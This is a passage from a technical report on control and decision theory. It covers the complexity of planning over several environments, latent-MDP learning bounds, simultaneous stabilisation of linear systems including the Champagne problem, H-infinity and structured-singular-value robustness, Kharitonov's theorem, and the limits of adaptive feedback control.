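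By the same reasoning, some other classes do not get harder as environments are added. In a blind MDP the policy receives no observations, so choosing a policy means choosing a sequence of actions. A hidden draw among blind MDPs is itself a blind MDP, so the problem is NP-complete with many environments, as it is with one. The same holds for POMDPs with deterministic transitions and signals.

Uncertainty about the sensors can be as hard to plan for as uncertainty about the process itself. Bovy and colleagues study processes in which the policy sees the true state at some moments and nothing at others. Planning is NP-complete if the chance of seeing each state is known, but PSPACE-complete if that chance differs between environments, even when the environments have the same transitions and rewards.

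The gap remains even if the policy can use only the current observation and the time. With this limit, planning for a single POMDP is NP-complete. Planning for several environments is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem whose complexity class lies between NP and PSPACE. The polynomials arise because the policy's unknown action probabilities are multiplied together along a path, and each environment adds a constraint on these products.

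### When nobody has written the list

All of these results assume that the designer has the tables. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study a learner who knows only the number of environments, M. At the start of each episode, a fair draw selects one of the M environments, and the learner never finds out which. The learner aims for a high average return over the draw rather than a high worst-case return. A website serving a stream of new users faces this kind of problem if the users fall into a few types that it cannot observe.

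In the worst case, with S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the best average takes at least on the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. With 20 states and five actions, the factor in front of 1/ε² is 2,500 for two environments, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. The growth is exponential in M as long as M is small compared with SA. This is a shortage of data, which no amount of computing power can make up for.

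The proof uses an example that works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns the reward, and only in one of the environments. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no information about which to try next, so the learner can do no better than try the sequences one by one. The transitions are deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from randomness in how states change.

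The number of episodes needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of environments if someone reveals the environment at the end of each episode. A hospital might learn a patient's genetic subtype from a test that comes back after the treatment has finished. That is too late to help the patient, but it lets the hospital keep separate records for each subtype. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm for this case, and their bound implies that roughly H³S²AM/ε² episodes of H steps are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. This grows only linearly with M, the number of environments.

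Without labels, the learner has to work out which environment each episode came from. Kwon and colleagues prove that it can do this if every pair of environments differs noticeably in every state and under every action, and it starts from rough but adequate estimates of the tables. In simulations with seven environments, 15 states and three actions, their algorithm found the optimal policy when it received the labels, and did equally well without them when its starting estimates were good. With random starting estimates, it settled on wrong tables and a poorer policy.

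A written list of candidate models is therefore very useful. Identifying which of ten known tables applies may take a few hundred observations, while learning the ten tables from unlabelled episodes may be infeasible.

### One linear controller for two linear systems

For linear systems, the corresponding question is whether one fixed linear controller can stabilise every system on a list. The mathematician Alexandre Eremenko gives the example of an aircraft that has to take off, land and fly level under the same controller. This is harder to determine for three systems than for two, for a different reason from those above.

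Take the balancing example from the start of the report, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), where b describes the motor. Suppose b is either 1 or 20. A rule u(t) = −k x(t) needs k between 0.2 and 2.2 in the first case and between 0.01 and 0.11 in the second, so no k works for both. However, the rule

u(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) − 0.15 x(t)

does. It remembers only its own last action. If b = 1, the tilt eventually shrinks by about 20% per step, and if b = 20, it oscillates while shrinking by about 23% per step. Memory is useful here even though this controller never works out which motor it has.

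To see when such a controller exists, let z stand for a delay of one step, so that z x(t) means x(t−1). The system is then (1 − 1.2z) x = b z u. Any linear controller with memory has the form d(z) u = −n(z) x, where d and n are polynomials with real coefficients. Substituting one equation into the other shows that disturbances die away exactly when

F(z) = d(z)(1 − 1.2z) + b z n(z)

has no root in the disc |z| ≤ 1.

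Now suppose the designer does not know which way the motor is wired, so b may be +1 or −1. At z = 0 the last term vanishes, and F has the same value for both wirings. At z = 5/6 the first term vanishes, and the two values of F have opposite signs (if they are zero, the system is already unstable). F must therefore cross zero between 0 and 5/6 for one of the wirings, which makes the loop unstable for that wiring. No linear controller can stabilize both wirings, however much memory it has. The push-and-watch controller described earlier succeeds because it is nonlinear, and a later section covers such controllers.

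The general theory describes each system by its transfer function, which in this example is b z/(1 − 1.2z). The roots of the numerator are its zeros and the roots of the denominator are its poles. In this notation, zeros and poles inside the unit disc are unstable. In *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems*, Guan, Wang and colleagues summarise what control theorists know for short lists of systems.

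A single system has a stabilising controller unless a zero cancels one of its unstable poles. The Youla–Kučera parametrisation then gives every linear stabilising controller, one for each stable transfer function q.

For two systems, the designer can use this list for the first system and look for a q that also stabilises the second. This is equivalent to using q to control a single auxiliary system built from the two originals. Since q must be stable, the designer needs a stable controller that stabilises the auxiliary system. Youla and co-authors found a simple test for whether one exists, the parity interlacing property. A system can be stabilised by a stable controller exactly when it has an even number of real unstable poles between each pair of its real unstable zeros.

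In the wiring problem, the auxiliary system is 2z(1 − 1.2z)/(1 − 2.4z), up to sign. Its zeros are at 0 and 0.83, and its one pole is at 0.42. No controller exists because the number of poles between the zeros is odd. For b = 1 and b = 20, the auxiliary system is 19z(1 − 1.2z)/(1 + 22.8z). The zeros are the same, but the pole is at −0.04, which is not between them, so a controller exists. The test takes a few lines of arithmetic, however large the controller is.

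### Three linear systems

No test of this kind exists for three systems. Vincent Blondel and Michel Gevers proved that the problem is "rationally undecidable", and with co-authors Blondel proposed an example to show how difficult a specific case can be. Known as the Champagne problem, it asks whether one controller can stabilise

p₁ = (2/17)(s − 1)/(s + 1), p₂ = (s − 1)²/((9s − 8)(s + 1)) and p₃ = 0.

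These are continuous-time systems. A change of variable turns them into 2δz, 2δz²/(z + δ) and 0, with δ = 1/17. The system p₃ = 0 does not respond to its input, so a controller stabilises it exactly when the controller itself is stable.

Any two of the three systems can share a controller. Since p₁ and p₃ are already stable, a controller that does nothing works for both. The controller 1/(2δ(δ − z)) stabilises p₁ and p₂, as substitution confirms, but it is unstable and so fails with p₃. For p₂ and p₃, the parity test shows that p₂ has a stable controller, because its only zeros in the disc coincide at z = 0, with no pole between them. Checking the systems pair by pair would therefore suggest that one controller exists for all three.

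Patel showed in 1999 that there is none, and the proof by Guan and colleagues is short. Suppose that c(z) stabilises all three, and let

f(z) = z + 2δz²c(z).

Stabilising p₃ means c has no poles in the disc, so f has none either. Stabilising p₁ means f is zero only at z = 0, where its slope is 1. Stabilising p₂ means f never takes the value −δ. But any function with the first two properties takes every value within 1/16 of zero, by a classical theorem of complex analysis. Since 1/17 is less than 1/16, f must take the value −δ somewhere, which is a contradiction.

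Guan and colleagues also prove that a common controller exists exactly when δ = 0 or |δ| > 1/16. Their theorem guarantees a controller just above this threshold, but finding one is hard. In 2002 the smallest positive δ with a published controller was about 0.149, more than twice the threshold. That controller had degree 9, meaning that its numerator and denominator were polynomials of degree up to 9.

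Rational undecidability concerns tests that add, subtract, multiply and divide the systems' coefficients, check the signs of the results, and combine the checks with "and" and "or", all in finitely many steps. The parity test for two systems can be written in this form, but Blondel and Gevers proved that no test of this form gives the right answer for every set of three systems.

Eremenko (2018), in *Simultaneous stabilization, avoidance and Goldberg's constants*, discusses an example that makes the reason visible. The systems z²/(z − δ), z²/(z + δ) and 0, with δ positive, have a common controller exactly when

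δ > 8π²/Γ(1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.457,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. This threshold is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A finite test built from arithmetic and sign checks, using only rational constants, can change its answer only at roots of such polynomials, so it must be wrong for some δ near 0.457.

A computer can still decide this family. Given a rational δ, it calculates the threshold to more and more digits until it can tell which side δ is on. It always stops, because the threshold is irrational and so δ can't equal it. "Undecidable" is therefore a weaker claim here than for products of two matrices, where no algorithm of any kind can exist.

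There is also a general procedure that finds a controller whenever one exists. For a controller of fixed degree, the stability conditions are polynomial inequalities in its coefficients, and Alfred Tarski showed in the 1950s that an algorithm can decide whether such inequalities have a solution. The procedure tests degree 0, then degree 1, and so on, but it never ends if no controller exists. Tarski's algorithm is also far too slow for all but trivial problems, and Guan and colleagues describe even its much-improved successors as very demanding.

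No known method has solved some specific cases. Blondel offered a kilogram of Belgian chocolate for finding the exact threshold in another one-parameter problem of this type, and Eremenko reports that it is "still wide open". In Eremenko's version, the threshold lies between 0.0145 and 0.1148.

An infinite family of systems can be easier than three separate ones. *Exact Decision and a Surjective Stabilizer Atlas for Affine Coprime-Factor Segments* (Qiu, 2026) considers a continuous segment of systems, in which the numerator and denominator of the transfer function vary linearly from one end to the other. In the balancing example, the systems with b from 1 to 20 form such a segment. The rule with memory, u(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) − 0.15 x(t), stabilises all of them, since it works for any b between 0.67 and 22.

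Qiu's method reduces the whole segment to a condition on one function. Let F₀ and F₁ be the versions of F at the two ends, and let A = F₁/F₀. At a fraction λ of the way along, the function that must have no roots in the disc is

(1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁ = F₀ [ (1 − λ) + λA ].

The bracket is zero exactly when A equals −(1 − λ)/λ, and as λ runs from just above 0 to 1, this expression takes every negative real value and zero. A controller that stabilises the first system therefore stabilises the whole segment exactly when A is never zero or a negative real number.

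For systems with one input and one output, this condition is easier to handle than the conditions for three separate systems. A function that avoids an entire half-line has a well-defined square root whose real part is always positive, and algebra can determine whether any such function passes through given points. With three separate systems, the function must avoid only isolated values, so it can wind around them, and the limits on this winding involve constants such as π and Γ(1/4).

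Qiu extends the reduction to systems with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, where A is a matrix and its eigenvalues must avoid the half-line. The remaining conditions become finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, which a later version of Tarski's method can decide. The procedure gives an exact yes or no without limiting the controller's degree, so it terminates even when no controller exists. It does not contradict the theorem of Blondel and Gevers because it applies only to segments that meet certain conditions. For example, no system along the segment may have an unstable pole that cancels with a zero. The segment from b = −1 to b = 1 violates this condition at b = 0, where the motor has no effect and the tilt grows whatever the controller does.

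## Distance from a nominal linear model

No single linear controller can stabilise two linear systems that differ only in the sign of the motor's effect, but one fixed controller can stabilise infinitely many systems if they all lie close enough to a nominal model. The size of a set around a nominal model is therefore best measured by its radius, which is how far its systems can lie from that model, rather than by the number of systems.

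### One unknown number

In the system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + noise, a lies within d of a known value a₀. The policy u(t) = −k x(t) makes the system stable exactly when |a − k| is below 1. It stabilizes every system in the set if this holds at both ends of the interval, so k must lie between a₀ + d − 1 and a₀ − d + 1. Such a k exists only if d is below 1, and then k = a₀ works.

For the pole with a₀ = 1.2, k can be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.7 if the radius is 0.5, but only between 1.1 and 1.3 if the radius is 0.9. If the radius is 1, no k works. This limit on the radius does not depend on a₀, so the allowable error in a is the same for a pole whose tilt would grow fiftyfold at every step as for one that would barely move.

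The guarantee weakens well before it disappears. With k = a₀, the long-run variance of the tilt can reach 1/(1 − d²) times the variance of the noise, which is 1.3 times at d = 0.5, 5.3 at d = 0.9 and 50 at d = 0.99.

### The small-gain theorem

To extend this calculation to larger systems, control engineers separate the part of the loop they know from the part they don't. Here the unknown part is the error a − a₀, which turns the state into an extra push w(t) = (a − a₀) x(t). The known part, M, describes how the controlled nominal system responds to such pushes:

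x(t+1) = (a₀ − k) x(t) + w(t).

In general, the unknown part, Δ, can be any stable linear system, with its own delays and internal dynamics. It might represent a flexible joint or a slow valve that the nominal model leaves out.

The H-infinity norm, written ‖Δ‖∞, measures the size of such errors. It is the largest factor by which a stable system can amplify a sine wave of any frequency. If the system has several inputs, the maximum also covers every way of dividing the signal among them. For the pole, ‖M‖∞ = 1/(1 − |a₀ − k|).

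The small-gain theorem says that a loop made of a stable M and an unknown stable Δ has these two properties, for any radius m:

- If ‖M‖∞ ≤ 1/m, the loop is stable for every Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < m.
- If ‖M‖∞ > 1/m, some stable Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < m makes the loop unstable.

The tolerated radius is therefore exactly 1/‖M‖∞. For the pole this is 1 − |a₀ − k|, in agreement with the direct calculation.

The first property holds because a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop and so dies away. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a set of workshop lectures, proves the second by constructing the harmful error. At the frequency where M amplifies most, Δ shrinks the signal just enough to cancel the amplification and delays it so that it returns in step with itself. The signal then comes back exactly as it left, so the oscillation never dies away.

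This construction works only if the set is a full ball, containing every stable linear system below the given gain. If the designer knows more about the error, the harmful Δ may not be in the set. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives the example of an error that shifts the phase of a sine wave by at most 30 degrees. The small-gain condition still guarantees stability in this case, but a loop that fails the condition may be stable for every error in the set.

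### Designing for the largest radius

H-infinity design can be used to search for the controller that minimizes ‖M‖∞ and so maximizes the tolerated radius. For a full ball this is tractable, because standard algorithms can check whether some linear controller achieves a given norm, and bisection then finds the smallest achievable norm.

For the pole, no linear controller can bring the norm below 1. A single push of size 1 moves the next state by 1 before any controller can react, so the response is at least as large as the push. The policy k = a₀ cancels the effect one step later, so its norm is exactly 1.

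This robustness reduces nominal performance. Suppose the designer wants to minimise the average of x² + u², with noise of variance 1. For a = 1.2, the best gain is k = 0.79, which gives an average of 1.95 but tolerates a radius of only 0.59. The most robust gain, k = 1.2, tolerates a radius of 1 but raises the average by 25%, to 2.44. If a is really 1.7, the average is 9.1 with the nominally optimal gain and 3.3 with the robust one.

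The loss of robustness can be far worse when the controller cannot measure the whole state. An optimal controller that measures it directly has a guaranteed margin: for example, the loop remains stable if the motor delivers little more than half its nominal force. In Doyle's 1978 counterexample, mentioned in the first section, a filter has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and no such guarantee survives. The system has two state variables and one sensor, and the filter assumes that the motor's gain is exactly 1. The loop becomes unstable if the true gain exceeds

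1 + 1/(f g), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the penalty on the state and σ is the strength of the noise driving the system. With q = σ = 1, an excess of 5.6% is enough to destabilise the loop. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough, although the controller is still optimal for the nominal model. Engineers had often raised q and σ to try to make a design less sensitive to errors, but here raising them makes it more sensitive.

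Robustness can also limit a controller's speed. NASA's lectures compare two controllers for a simple system whose model is accurate to 10% at low frequencies and much less accurate at high ones. The slower controller responds to commands up to about 6 radians per second and tolerates 3.3 times the assumed error. The faster one responds up to about 30 radians per second but tolerates only 0.70 times the assumed error. An error of that size makes it oscillate at 199 radians per second, where the model is very poor. The controllers' phase margins, which measure how much extra phase lag the nominal loop can take, are 91 and 76 degrees, so both look safe by this traditional measure.

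### Covering a list with a ball

A designer with a list of models can enclose it in a ball and apply H-infinity design to that ball. *dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025) describes an open-source Python package that does this. The package computes the relative error of each model at each frequency, finds weights just large enough to cover all the errors, and fits a smooth function that lies above those weights. The paper demonstrates it on 40 variants of the actuators that move an aircraft's rudder and ailerons.

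Designing a controller for the listed systems can be very hard with only three of them, while designing one for the ball is easy however many are listed. However, the ball also contains models that are not on the list. In the pole example with a = 1.2 and a motor gain b of either 1 or 20, the nominal gain that minimises the larger relative error is 10.5, which gives an error of 90% in both cases. No linear controller for this pole tolerates a relative error of more than 1/1.2, or 83%, if the error can be any stable linear system. H-infinity design over the ball therefore fails, although the controller with memory in the previous section stabilises both systems.

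### Errors with a known pattern

When errors arise in separate components, a full ball includes errors that cannot occur. Suppose that a system has two channels, and at some frequency the known part M turns the pushes w₁ and w₂ into the signals

z₁ = 0.3 w₁ + 10 w₂

z₂ = 0.004 w₁ + 0.3 w₂.

This M can amplify a signal about tenfold, so the small-gain theorem gives a radius of about 0.1. The harmful error feeds a tenth of z₁ into w₂, which M then amplifies by 10. That path does not exist if each component's error acts only within its own channel, so that w₁ = δ₁ z₁ and w₂ = δ₂ z₂. A signal that M amplifies by 10 from channel 2 to channel 1 can then return only through the factor 0.004. The loop tolerates any errors smaller than 2, which is twenty times the radius for the full ball.

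The structured singular value μ measures this larger tolerance. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given pattern for which I − MΔ is singular),

with μ(M) = 0 if there is no such Δ. When I − MΔ is singular, a signal can circulate around the loop without dying away. For the two-channel M above, μ is 0.5. If μ is at most 1/m at every frequency, the loop is stable for every error of the given pattern with norm below m. Restricting the pattern removes candidates from the search for the smallest harmful Δ, so μ can never exceed the largest amplification of M. Packard and Doyle note that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

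Sometimes the pattern makes no difference. NASA's lectures use a simplified spinning satellite, for which the tolerated radius over the full ball is 0.0995. If constant errors δ₁ and δ₂ affect only their own control channels, stability requires

1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101 δ₁δ₂ > 0.

When only one channel is varied at a time, the loop stays stable until that channel loses its whole signal, at δ = −1. But simultaneous errors of 0.0995 in one channel and −0.0995 in the other bring the loop to the edge of instability, as the test over the full ball predicts. Testing the channels separately therefore overstates the tolerated radius about tenfold.

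Robustness also depends on whether the error is a fixed number or can have dynamics of its own. Suppose the pole's controller is u(t) = −1.2 x(t) − 0.9 x(t−1). If a = 1.2 + e, the loop is x(t+1) = e x(t) − 0.9 x(t−1), which is stable for any constant e between −1.9 and 1.9. But an unmodelled delayed push of −0.1 x(t−1) turns the nominal loop into x(t+1) = −x(t−1), which oscillates forever. The table compares three controllers for the pole, with the cost defined as before.

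| Controller | Nominal cost | Radius, constant error in a | Radius, any stable linear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(t) = −0.79 x(t) | 1.95 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| u(t) = −1.2 x(t) | 2.44 | 1 | 1 |
| u(t) = −1.2 x(t) − 0.9 x(t−1) | 17.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

A designer who is sure that the model's only error is a wrong constant can nearly double the radius by using memory, but the resulting design performs poorly on the nominal model. It is also the most fragile of the three designs if the model leaves out a small delay as well.

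### Bounding the structured singular value

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard if some of the errors are unknown real constants. Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994) prove this in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, starting from the NP-hard problem of maximising a quadratic function whose variables each lie in an interval. They turn each variable into an unknown constant in a feedback loop, so deciding whether the quadratic can reach a given size becomes deciding whether μ can. The new problem has fewer than four times as many parameters as the original. As in the clique problem described earlier, the difficulty comes from products of unknowns.

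The problem remains hard when errors with dynamics are added, which matters because models of real systems always leave some dynamics out. The proof does not cover the case where every error has dynamics. Braatz and colleagues conclude that exact methods are futile except on small problems, but they expect good approximations to be possible on typical problems.

In practice, engineers compute an upper and a lower bound on μ. The upper bound comes from changing the units in which each channel's signals are measured. In the two-channel example, measuring the signals of channel 1 in units 50 times larger divides the entry 10 by 50 and multiplies the entry 0.004 by 50. Both become 0.2, and the largest amplification of the rescaled M is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The errors δ₁ and δ₂ do not change, because each one's input and output are in the same units. For a general pattern, the bound is

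μ(M) ≤ minimum over D of σ(D M D⁻¹),

where σ is the largest amplification and D ranges over the rescalings that leave every error of the given pattern unchanged. Packard and Doyle show that the search for D is convex, so standard solvers find the best one efficiently. The reciprocal of the bound is a radius that the loop certainly tolerates. For some simple patterns the bound equals μ, but in general it can be too high, and the guarantee is then more cautious than it needs to be.

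Any error that destabilises the loop gives a lower bound on μ. Packard and Doyle describe an iterative method for finding such errors, whose running time grows roughly with the square of the problem's size. It usually works well, but it sometimes fails to converge or converges to a value below μ. If the upper and lower bounds are close, the designer knows the tolerated radius almost exactly, however hard the problem is in the worst case.

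*Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) extends the lower bound on μ to systems without a reliable model. It gives an algorithm that estimates the bound from data, with update rules like those of Packard and Doyle. A lower bound can reveal that a loop is fragile, but certifying that the loop is safe still requires an upper bound.

### D-K iteration

Designing a controller for errors of a known pattern means choosing the controller K and the rescaling D together. For a fixed D, the best K comes from ordinary H-infinity design. For a fixed K, finding the best D is convex. The joint problem is not convex, so the usual method, D-K iteration, alternates between them. Adams and colleagues set out the steps:

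1. Start with D = I, which means no rescaling.
2. Find the controller K that minimises the H-infinity norm of the rescaled loop.
3. For this K, compute the upper bound on μ and the best D at each frequency on a grid. If the bound is at most 1 at all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, fit a stable transfer function to the values of D and return to step 2.

The bound of 1 applies when the designer has scaled the model so that the largest expected model error has norm 1. The same procedure can also guarantee performance, such as keeping the tracking error below a given multiple of the disturbance for every model in the set. To do this, Adams and colleagues add a fictitious model error that feeds the tracking error back into the disturbance. If the loop is stable for every such fictitious error and every real one, it also meets the performance requirement.

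D-K iteration can stop at a controller that is not the best one, and a check on a frequency grid can miss a narrow peak between two grid points. In 1993, Packard and Doyle reported that nobody had found a way to minimise the upper bound over controllers by convex optimisation. *Design of Input-Output Observers for a Population of Systems* (2025) still reports no direct method for finding controllers that minimise μ, although it adds that D-K iteration works well in practice. Adams and colleagues' package makes the method freely available, with the same algorithm. It also treats every error as dynamic, so its guarantee can be much too cautious when the error is an unknown constant. For the memory controller in the table, the guarantee would be 0.1 instead of 1.9.

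### Four checks or a billion

Unknown constants are sometimes easy to handle exactly. Kharitonov's theorem, mentioned in the first section, needs only four checks to establish stability (all roots with negative real parts) for an infinite family of polynomials

p(s) = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + … + cₙsⁿ

whose coefficients vary independently, each in its own interval, and whose leading coefficient is never zero. The coefficients of the four polynomials to check, starting from c₀, follow these patterns, which repeat every four terms:

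- lower, lower, upper, upper
- upper, upper, lower, lower
- lower, upper, upper, lower
- upper, lower, lower, upper

A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, which gives 1,024 combinations of interval endpoints, but only four need to be checked. Four are also enough at degree 29, where there are about a billion combinations.

The reason is geometric. At a point s = iω on the imaginary axis, the even powers of s are real and the odd powers are imaginary. The possible values of p(iω) therefore fill a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, and the four special polynomials give its corners. As ω increases, the rectangle moves, and the family can contain an unstable polynomial only if the rectangle reaches zero. The value of a stable polynomial turns anticlockwise around zero as ω increases, so if zero lay on a horizontal side, the left-hand corner would have to move down while the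 right-hand one moved up. This is impossible because the side stays horizontal. A similar argument rules out the vertical sides.

The theorem needs independent coefficients, and physical parameters rarely provide them. The mass of a vehicle, for example, usually affects several coefficients at once. Nor does it extend to matrices whose entries vary. Consider

x₁(t+1) = 3q x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 3(1 − q) x₁(t),

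with q between 0 and 1. At q = 0 and q = 1 the state reaches zero within two steps, but at q = 1/2 it can grow by half at every step. Both ends of the interval are stable while the middle is not.

Checking the corners is enough if the designer requires a stronger property, a common Lyapunov function. This is a function V(x) = xᵀPx, with P positive definite, that measures the state's size and shrinks at every step under every model in the set. Suppose the matrix A in x(t+1) = A x(t) depends linearly on k parameters, each in its own interval, so the possible parameter values form a box. For a fixed x, V(Ax) is a convex function of the parameters, so it is largest at a corner of the box. If V shrinks at every corner, it shrinks throughout the box. In the example above, no single V shrinks at both ends, so the test correctly fails.

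The search for P is convex and each corner is easy to check, but a box with k parameters can require checking up to 2ᵏ corners. That is 1,024 corners for k = 10 and about a billion for k = 30.

A common Lyapunov function also guarantees stability if the parameters change at every step, so the test can be too strict for constant parameters. The memory controller in the table tolerates any constant error in a below 1.9. But if the error alternates between 1.8 and −1.8, the state can grow almost fivefold every two steps, so no common Lyapunov function exists for that range.

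A full ball of errors requires no corner checks. Packard and Doyle, in *Quadratic Stability with Real and Complex Perturbations*, note that a common Lyapunov function then exists exactly when the loop meets an H-infinity norm condition, which a single calculation can check. They show that this equivalence fails for structured errors. With 30 separate parameters, a designer can enclose the box in a larger set that is easier to check, which makes the guarantee more conservative, or test a random sample of models and accept a guarantee that covers only most of the box.

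## Sets too large for any controller

A fixed gain can stabilise x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + noise for every a in an interval only if the interval is shorter than 2. An adaptive controller, which estimates the value of a as it runs, can handle much longer intervals. Adaptive control also has limits, and some of them apply to every policy, linear or nonlinear, regardless of its memory and computing time.

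### An unknown constant of any size

Suppose a is constant and the noise never exceeds some bound w. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, give a controller that keeps the state bounded for any a, without using w or a range for a.

1. At time 0, do nothing. (The starting state must not be zero.)
2. At each later time t, find the earlier time i at which the state was largest in size.
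3. Estimate a from what happened next, as â = (x(i+1) − u(i))/x(i).
4. Apply u(t) = −â x(t).

The noise makes the estimate wrong by at most w/|x(i)|, so the largest earlier state gives the most reliable estimate. The next state therefore satisfies

|x(t+1)| ≤ w |x(t)| / (largest earlier |x|) + w.

If x(t) is not a new record, the next state is at most 2w. If x(t) is a new record and the previous record was above 2w, the next state is smaller than x(t), and no further record can follow. So the state cannot grow without bound.

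Take a = 50, w = 1 and x(0) = 1. The controller does nothing at first, so with unfavourable noise the state jumps to 51. The controller then estimates a as 51 and applies a large second action of −2,601. The error in that estimate, together with the noise, takes the state to −52. The next estimate is accurate to within 1/51, so the next state is at most about 2 in size.

### Growth that outruns the estimate

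Learning can fail when the response is steeper than linear. Let

x(t+1) = θ |x(t)|^b + u(t) + w(t+1),

where the designer knows the exponent b but not the constant θ. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys the result for Gaussian noise and a Gaussian θ. If b is below 4, a controller based on least-squares estimates keeps the state stable. If b is 4 or more, then under every policy there is a positive probability that the state grows without limit, faster than exponentially. Li and Xie prove that the threshold is also 4 when the noise is bounded, even if the designer knows the bound.

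The number comes from a race between the estimate and the state. Li and Xie's controller carries over with |x|^b in place of x. Noise leaves an error of up to w/|x(t−1)|^b in the estimate of θ, and the next step multiplies that error by |x(t)|^b. If each state is larger than the last and w = 1, the next state can be about (|x(t)|/|x(t−1)|)^b in size. In terms of the logarithm z of the state's size,

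z(t+1) = b [ z(t) − z(t−1) ].

Solutions of the form z(t) = λ^t require λ² − bλ + b = 0. For b below 4, this equation has no real roots, so every solution oscillates and a rising sequence must eventually turn down. For b of 4 or more, some solutions rise forever. The table shows the recursion starting from states of size 10 and 100.

| b | Sizes of successive states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 100, 1,000, 1,000, then about 2 |
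| 3.9 | 10, 100, 7,900, …, a peak near 10¹³⁷, then falling |
| 4 | 10, 100, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶, and so on |

At b = 3.9 the controller is stable in the theorem's sense, which requires only that the state stay bounded, but no physical system could withstand such a peak.

The limit applies to other controllers too. After each step, an interval of θ values remains consistent with the record, because the noise could account for the difference. Whatever input the controller chooses next, some of those values would send the state far away. Li and Xie's proof works for any starting interval for θ, however narrow, if the first state is large enough. Reducing the radius of the uncertainty set therefore enlarges the region of safe starting states but never makes the system stabilisable from every starting state.

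Without noise, one transition from a nonzero state reveals θ exactly, so the problem disappears. Some earlier designs relied on noise-free models, and one such design stabilises the system for every b. Li and Xie point out that when b ≥ 4, that design cannot withstand even bounded noise.

A second unknown constant lowers the tolerable growth. Guo gives a test for sums of powers with unknown coefficients. For two powers b₁ > b₂, no policy keeps the mean square of the state bounded if

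z³ − b₁z² + (b₁ − b₂)z + b₂

is negative for some z between 1 and b₁. With b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 2, it equals −0.088 at z = 1.8. A designer can therefore cope with an unknown multiple of x³, but not with unknown multiples of both x³ and x². With enough unknown terms, any highest power above 1 is generally too much. If the response is completely unknown, some limit on its slope is necessary.

### A completely unknown response

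Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, found the exact limit for

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where x is a single number, the noise is bounded, and f can be any function whose generalised Lipschitz slope is at most L. This slope is

‖f‖ = lim as α → ∞ of: sup over x and y of |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α).

Equivalently, the slope of f is the infimum of the numbers ℓ for which some constant c satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ|x − y| + c for all x and y. The constant c allows for jumps, so only steepness over long distances counts. Every bounded function has slope 0, and f(x) = ax has slope |a|.

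Some policy stabilises every such f exactly when

L < 3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.914.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a linear system with a = 50 is controllable. If f is known to be linear, its response at one state determines its response everywhere, whereas if f can be any function, a response observed at one state is informative only about nearby states.

The controller that achieves the limit uses exactly this kind of information.

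1. Record every state visited and the response there, x(i+1) − u(i), which equals f(x(i)) plus noise.
2. At the current state, find the nearest state visited earlier, and take its response as the estimate of f(x(t)).
3. If that neighbour is within a chosen small distance ε, cancel the estimated response and steer to any desired target.
4. If the neighbour is further away, cancel the estimated response and aim for the midpoint between the lowest and highest states visited so far.

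Aiming for the midpoint is cautious. The estimate may be poor, and the midpoint allows the largest error in either direction before the state leaves the range already explored.

The threshold follows from how fast that range can widen. Let R(k) be its width after the k-th widening. The state that caused the last widening lies R(k) − R(k−1) beyond the old range, and its nearest neighbour is the old endpoint. Ignoring noise and the constant c, the estimate is wrong by at most L times that distance, so the next state lands within L[R(k) − R(k−1)] of the midpoint. Since each end of the range is R(k)/2 from the midpoint, the new width is at most

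R(k+1) = L [ R(k) − R(k−1) ] + R(k)/2.

Li and Shi (2017) also use this recursion in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*. Substituting R(k) = λ^k gives λ² − (L + 1/2)λ + L = 0. When L is between 3/2 − √2 (about 0.086) and 3/2 + √2 (about 2.914), this equation has no real roots, so the recursion oscillates and the range cannot keep widening. When L is below 0.086, the roots are real but less than 1, and the widening dies out. When L is 2.914 or more, both roots exceed 1, so the range can keep widening.

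Suppose the width has just grown from 1 to 2. With L = 2, it can grow to 3 and then to 3.5, but no further. With L = 3, it can double every time, to 4, 8, 16 and so on. With L = 2.9, just inside the limit, it can reach about 16 billion before it stops growing.

No other policy can do better. When the state is a distance d outside the explored range, the observations allow f to take any value there within Ld of its value at the nearest endpoint. Whatever action the policy takes, one of the two extreme values puts the next state at least Ld from the midpoint of that range. At or above the threshold, choosing that value at every step builds an f that satisfies the slope limit and drives the state to infinity. Xie and Guo prove that such an f exists for every feedback law and every starting state.

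Knowing more about f raises the limit. If the designer knows that f is symmetric, with f(−x) = f(x), each visit to a state x also gives the response at −x. The explored range is then symmetric about zero, and its half-width m follows m(k+1) = L[m(k) − m(k−1)]. This is the recursion from the growth problem with L in place of b, so the limit is 4.

Xie and Guo note that the controller can avoid needing unlimited memory by dividing the line into small intervals and keeping one observation for each. This adds only a bounded error to the estimates.

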